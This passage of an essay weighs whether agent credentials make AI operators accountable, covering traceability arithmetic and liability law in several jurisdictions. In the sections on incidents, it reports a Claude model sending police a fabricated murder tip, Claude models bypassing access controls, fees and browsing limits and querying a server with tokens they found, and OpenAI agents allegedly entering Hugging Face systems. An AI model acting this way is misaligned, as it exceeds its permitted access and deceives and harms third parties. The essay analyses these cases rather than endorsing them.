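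Logging everything would be expensive, though. A million agents with one-hour certificates would produce 24 million entries a day, more than twice the number of certificates Let's Encrypt issues on a busy day. Including delegation credentials would also make people's travel plans public. It would be more practical to log only each operator's long-term certificate and the number of agents under it.

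## Does identifying the operator make anyone accountable?

A credential that names an agent's operator tells an injured party whom to complain to. To get money back or see anyone punished, they also need proof of what went wrong, a law or contract that holds somebody responsible, and a way to enforce the result. They also have to notice the harm. In July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the police didn't learn what had happened for almost 12 weeks, mostly because nobody had noticed.

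### From an act to a remedy

Suppose Wayfare's agent has spent $2,300 and the traveller wants the extra $800 back. She needs every link in this chain:

| Link | In the travel example | What a credential contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | She notices the charge | Nothing, unless software checks the limit |
| Agent | The airline's records show which agent placed the order | The agent's signature on the order |
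| Operator | The agent belongs to Wayfare | A certificate that names the company |
| Authorisation | She had allowed $1,500 | The delegation credential she signed |
| Legal duty | A law or contract makes Wayfare answer for the mistake | Nothing by itself |
| Consequence | Wayfare pays, or a court makes it pay | Nothing, unless Wayfare has posted a bond |

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that only a reliable path from a harmful act to a definite person or company carries legal force. Monitoring, reputation and preventive limits are useful, but someone can watch an anonymous agent's every move and still have nobody to sue. The paper is right that a lawsuit needs a defendant, but it also needs a duty that the defendant broke, and the defendant must be able to pay. The paper acknowledges part of this problem by noting that the person on record may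 be a front for whoever is responsible.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials in which a human signs for what an agent may do, and claims that this creates "non-repudiable liability". But the signing key's owner can still say that a thief used the key or that a web page misled the agent. Even if neither is true, a court would still have to decide who pays. The paper's proposal to tie collateral to an agent's actions in advance is more useful, because it leaves some money to pay a claim.

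Some invented numbers show how much the other links matter. Suppose people notice half of all harmful acts, the three identity links (agent, operator and authorisation) each hold 60% of the time, and the legal duty and the consequence each hold 70% of the time. If the links are independent, a harmful act leads to a remedy in 0.5 × 0.6³ × 0.7², or about 5%, of cases. Credentials that raise each identity link to 95% would increase this to 21%, but even perfect credentials could not raise it above 25%.

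### Five handovers

Tracing an act gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. If they record each handover with probability *q*, and gaps in the records are independent, an investigator can follow all *n* handovers with probability

*q*^*n*

The arithmetic is the same as for a chain of PGP introducers. With *q* at 95%, a chain of five handovers is fully traceable about 77% of the time, and a chain of ten about 60%. For a chain of five to be fully traceable 95% of the time, agents would have to record each handover about 99% of the time.

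A gap doesn't always end the investigation. If the third of five records is missing, the investigator can ask the companies on either side of the gap whom they dealt with. Gaps are also unlikely to be independent. Agents inside one company probably share a log, so if it fails, all their records are lost together. A dishonest operator will also leave gaps wherever they help it most.

A service can avoid relying on other people's logs by demanding the whole chain of permissions before it acts, as the airline did in the travel example. It could then trace every order it accepted. But if links went missing at the same rate, it would have to refuse 23% of orders that came through five handovers. Most of those orders would be legitimate, and few airlines would tolerate refusing them.

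### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

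ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic's own report). So 72 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and nine more before it told the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic most likely found the tip by searching transcripts of what its models had done. It had found more serious incidents that way, in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases. That search missed some transcripts it should have included, so an incident from January came to light only in August, when staff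 were gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged.

Once Anthropic had found the tip, attributing it was easy because the company had a record of its model writing it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the matching entry among the site's tips, marked as spam. It had never reached a detective. In Philadelphia, the operator knew about the act first and had to tell the victim, whereas agent credentials are meant to help a victim who already knows about an act find the operator.

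A credential would therefore probably not have shortened the delay by much. The police had no reason to trace a tip they had never read, and a signed tip would have gone to spam too. A signature would have helped if a detective had taken the tip seriously, because the contact fields were empty and the police would have had little besides technical records to trace it with. A credential could also have stopped the tip from being submitted, but only if Anthropic's test agent had one and the site checked for signatures and refused forms from agents.

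The nine-day delay after the discovery had a different cause. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had finished a technical review. Requiring companies to notify victims within three days of discovery would have saved six days, while searching the transcripts every week could have saved about two months.

Anthropic's instructions to the model also had a gap. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." A delegation credential like the traveller's lists what an agent may do and forbids everything else, so it would have stopped the tip if the site or Anthropic's software had enforced it. But such a list is much easier to write for a holiday than for a test in which the model was supposed to think of its own tasks.

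### When the trail points elsewhere

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases that would have been harder for a victim to trace. Claude exploited software flaws, got around fees and access controls, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. According to Bot Mutiny, one model found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. The server's logs would presumably have shown the map's token, so an investigator starting from them might have suspected the map's software or any of its visitors.

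A credential is little help here, because an agent working around a restriction may not attach one. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic, which left out the names of the organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, but outsiders can't easily check that. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

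Anthropic also decided most of the consequences. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and it built tools that blocked all the reported cases in its own tests. A court might have struggled to do more about the tip. In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing you have none, so a prosecutor would have to find somebody who knew. By Anthropic's account, nobody there did until September.

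### Whom does the law hold responsible?

Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. That still seems true of the United States and the European Union, though another country may have passed a law since. Courts can still find someone liable under general rules that are much older than AI agents. The American dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, for example, has centered on a 1986 hacking law and on contract law.

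**United States.** Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. American courts generally treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it, since only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. The traveller may therefore owe the airline the full $2,300 and have to recover the $800 from Wayfare, whose terms of service may limit what it pays. Someone outside the contract, such as a person an AI agent defames, would usually have to prove that the operator or developer was careless or that its product was defective.

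A credential could still affect the outcome by changing what the airline knew. If the airline had received the traveller's signed limit of $1,500 and sold the ticket for $2,300 anyway, it could hardly claim to have believed she had agreed to the price. Courts already reason this way about human agents and would probably do the same for software. The loss might then fall on the airline, so airlines would have a reason either to check the limits or to avoid asking for them.

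**European Union.** The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk but, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, doesn't assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond its mandate. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so victims have to prove that a defect harmed them, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but it leaves purely financial losses, such as the traveller's $800, to national law.

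**Singapore.** The most relevant case is probably *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the seller. To decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known, because the program did only what the programmer had written. A language model takes many steps that no programmer wrote, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge settles the question. Singapore also issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026, but it is guidance and doesn't assign liability for losses.

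### Is existing law enough?

The argument for keeping existing law is that it already holds people responsible for their tools. A Canadian tribunal applied it without difficulty in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. Judges can also adapt general rules case by case, whereas a special law for agents could be out of date within a year or two.

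Critics can reply that treating agents as tools sometimes makes it too easy for operators to avoid liability. If a human clerk at a travel company carelessly harms someone in the course of the job, the company is usually liable even if it chose and supervised the clerk well. That rule covers people, so when software makes the same mistake, the victim generally has to show that someone at the company was careless, and the logs that might prove it belong to the company. The developer can blame the operator's instructions, the operator can blame the model, and both can blame what the user typed.

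Existing law therefore looks adequate for most purchases, where there is a contract and a receipt. It is weaker for people who never dealt with the operator. Making operators liable for their agents, as employers are for their staff, would help those people more than a better credential would. That liability would also make agents more expensive, and it could bankrupt a small operator over an error in a model it had rented.

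Large companies can also be hard to hold liable, even when everyone knows who they are. ABC News reports that OpenAI agents allegedly accessed the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without permission during a security test, and that an AI safety group sued OpenAI over it. No credential could settle the dispute, which is about what OpenAI owes and to whom.

### Operators out of reach

Suppose Wayfare is properly registered in a country whose courts won't enforce American judgments. The traveller knows who took her instructions, but it wouldn't make sense to hire a foreign lawyer to recover $800. If Wayfare is a shell company, she could win the case and still have nothing to collect.

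It is often easier to pursue someone closer. The traveller's bank may be able to reverse the card payment without a court, but this takes the money from the airline, which may have done nothing wrong. When the manufacturer is abroad, the EU's directive lets victims claim from an importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, but an agent that people use directly over the internet may have neither. When there is no payment or product, as with a false tip, the service may only be able to block the operator.

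Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home, where its developer has no transcripts and can't switch it off. Anthropic could search its transcripts because its models ran on systems it controlled. With a downloaded model, the only logs may belong to the person who caused the harm, so investigators would have to rely on payment and hosting records, as they do with criminal websites.

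Making the developer liable would at least put liability on a company with assets. But the developer can't supervise strangers' computers, and the risk of liability might lead it to stop releasing models that many people use harmlessly. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A business that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for the software's defects, which seems sensible because the business can test the product and insure it.

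### No anonymous agents?

Companies that sell identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline, according to He and colleagues. They register every agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation, and monitor what it does. These companies profit from demand for such controls, but there is a real argument for them. Agents are easy to create and can readily operate across companies, so without registration a victim may never find anyone to hold responsible.

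Flanagan agrees that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but her worry about services combining what they know about a person applies here too. Even the reason for using an agent can be private, for example when a disability makes websites hard to use. An identifier can expose someone without containing a name, because if a clinic, a shop and a letting agency all see the same code, at least one of them probably knows who the customer is.

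Giving each customer a different code for each service, as personhood credentials do, would prevent most of this. Wayfare would keep the list matching codes to customers, and if something went wrong, the airline would ask Wayfare who the customer was. This is enough when the operator is honest and a court can compel it to answer, but it fails if the operator has lost the list or made up the customers. A deposit could pay victims for small losses without anyone learning the customer's name, but it wouldn't help the police find someone who used an agent to commit a serious crime.

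### An identity in two halves

He and colleagues describe a Chinese design in which businesses never learn who is behind an agent, but the authorities can find out. It works roughly like this:

1. The user proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police.
2. The user registers the agent's public key with a second service, controlled by the State Information Center, another government body. This service knows the user only by a pseudonym that it shares with no other service.
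3. When a business requires proof, the agent signs its request. The business learns that the agent belongs to a verified person or organisation, but not which one.
4. If the agent causes harm, an investigating authority makes the Center reveal the pseudonym behind the agent and makes the ministry reveal the person behind the pseudonym.

He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding" because neither body can identify the user alone. Users verify their identity only once but must link each new agent separately, which slows bulk agent creation a little. Some subagents inherit their parent agent's link. Revocation takes effect the next time a business checks a request.

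This addresses much of Flanagan's concern about services. A site that only compares fares does not need a passenger's name, though an airline still does. But within one service, the agent's identifier still links all the requests the agent has signed. If the agent uses the same identifier elsewhere, services could compare their records of it, even without a name.

The protection against the state is much weaker, as He and colleagues admit. The mathematics doesn't prevent the authorities from joining the two halves, so the user has to rely on due process, which means that officials must have proper legal grounds, follow a fixed procedure, and answer to someone if they don't. He and colleagues argue that an order to two agencies at least leaves records in both. Those records protect the user only if an independent court or the public can see and act on them. The police ministry also holds one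 of the halves, so when the police want a name, they need only one other body to cooperate.

The paper leaves open whether China's legal system provides enough due process, calling this a legal question outside its scope. The user's anonymity depends on that due process, and China's courts, which answer to the Communist Party, cannot easily refuse the state. Some of the paper's writers work for bodies that run the system, which was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. The paper predates the launch and reports no results from use.

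Other countries could divide the halves differently, for example between a court and a private body with a duty to challenge improper requests. Cryptography could also split the secret among several holders, so that none could reveal a name alone. He and colleagues point out that this arrangement has the same weakness if one government can compel all the holders. Putting some holders abroad would make abuse harder, but it would also slow honest investigations, and the foreign holders might refuse to help.
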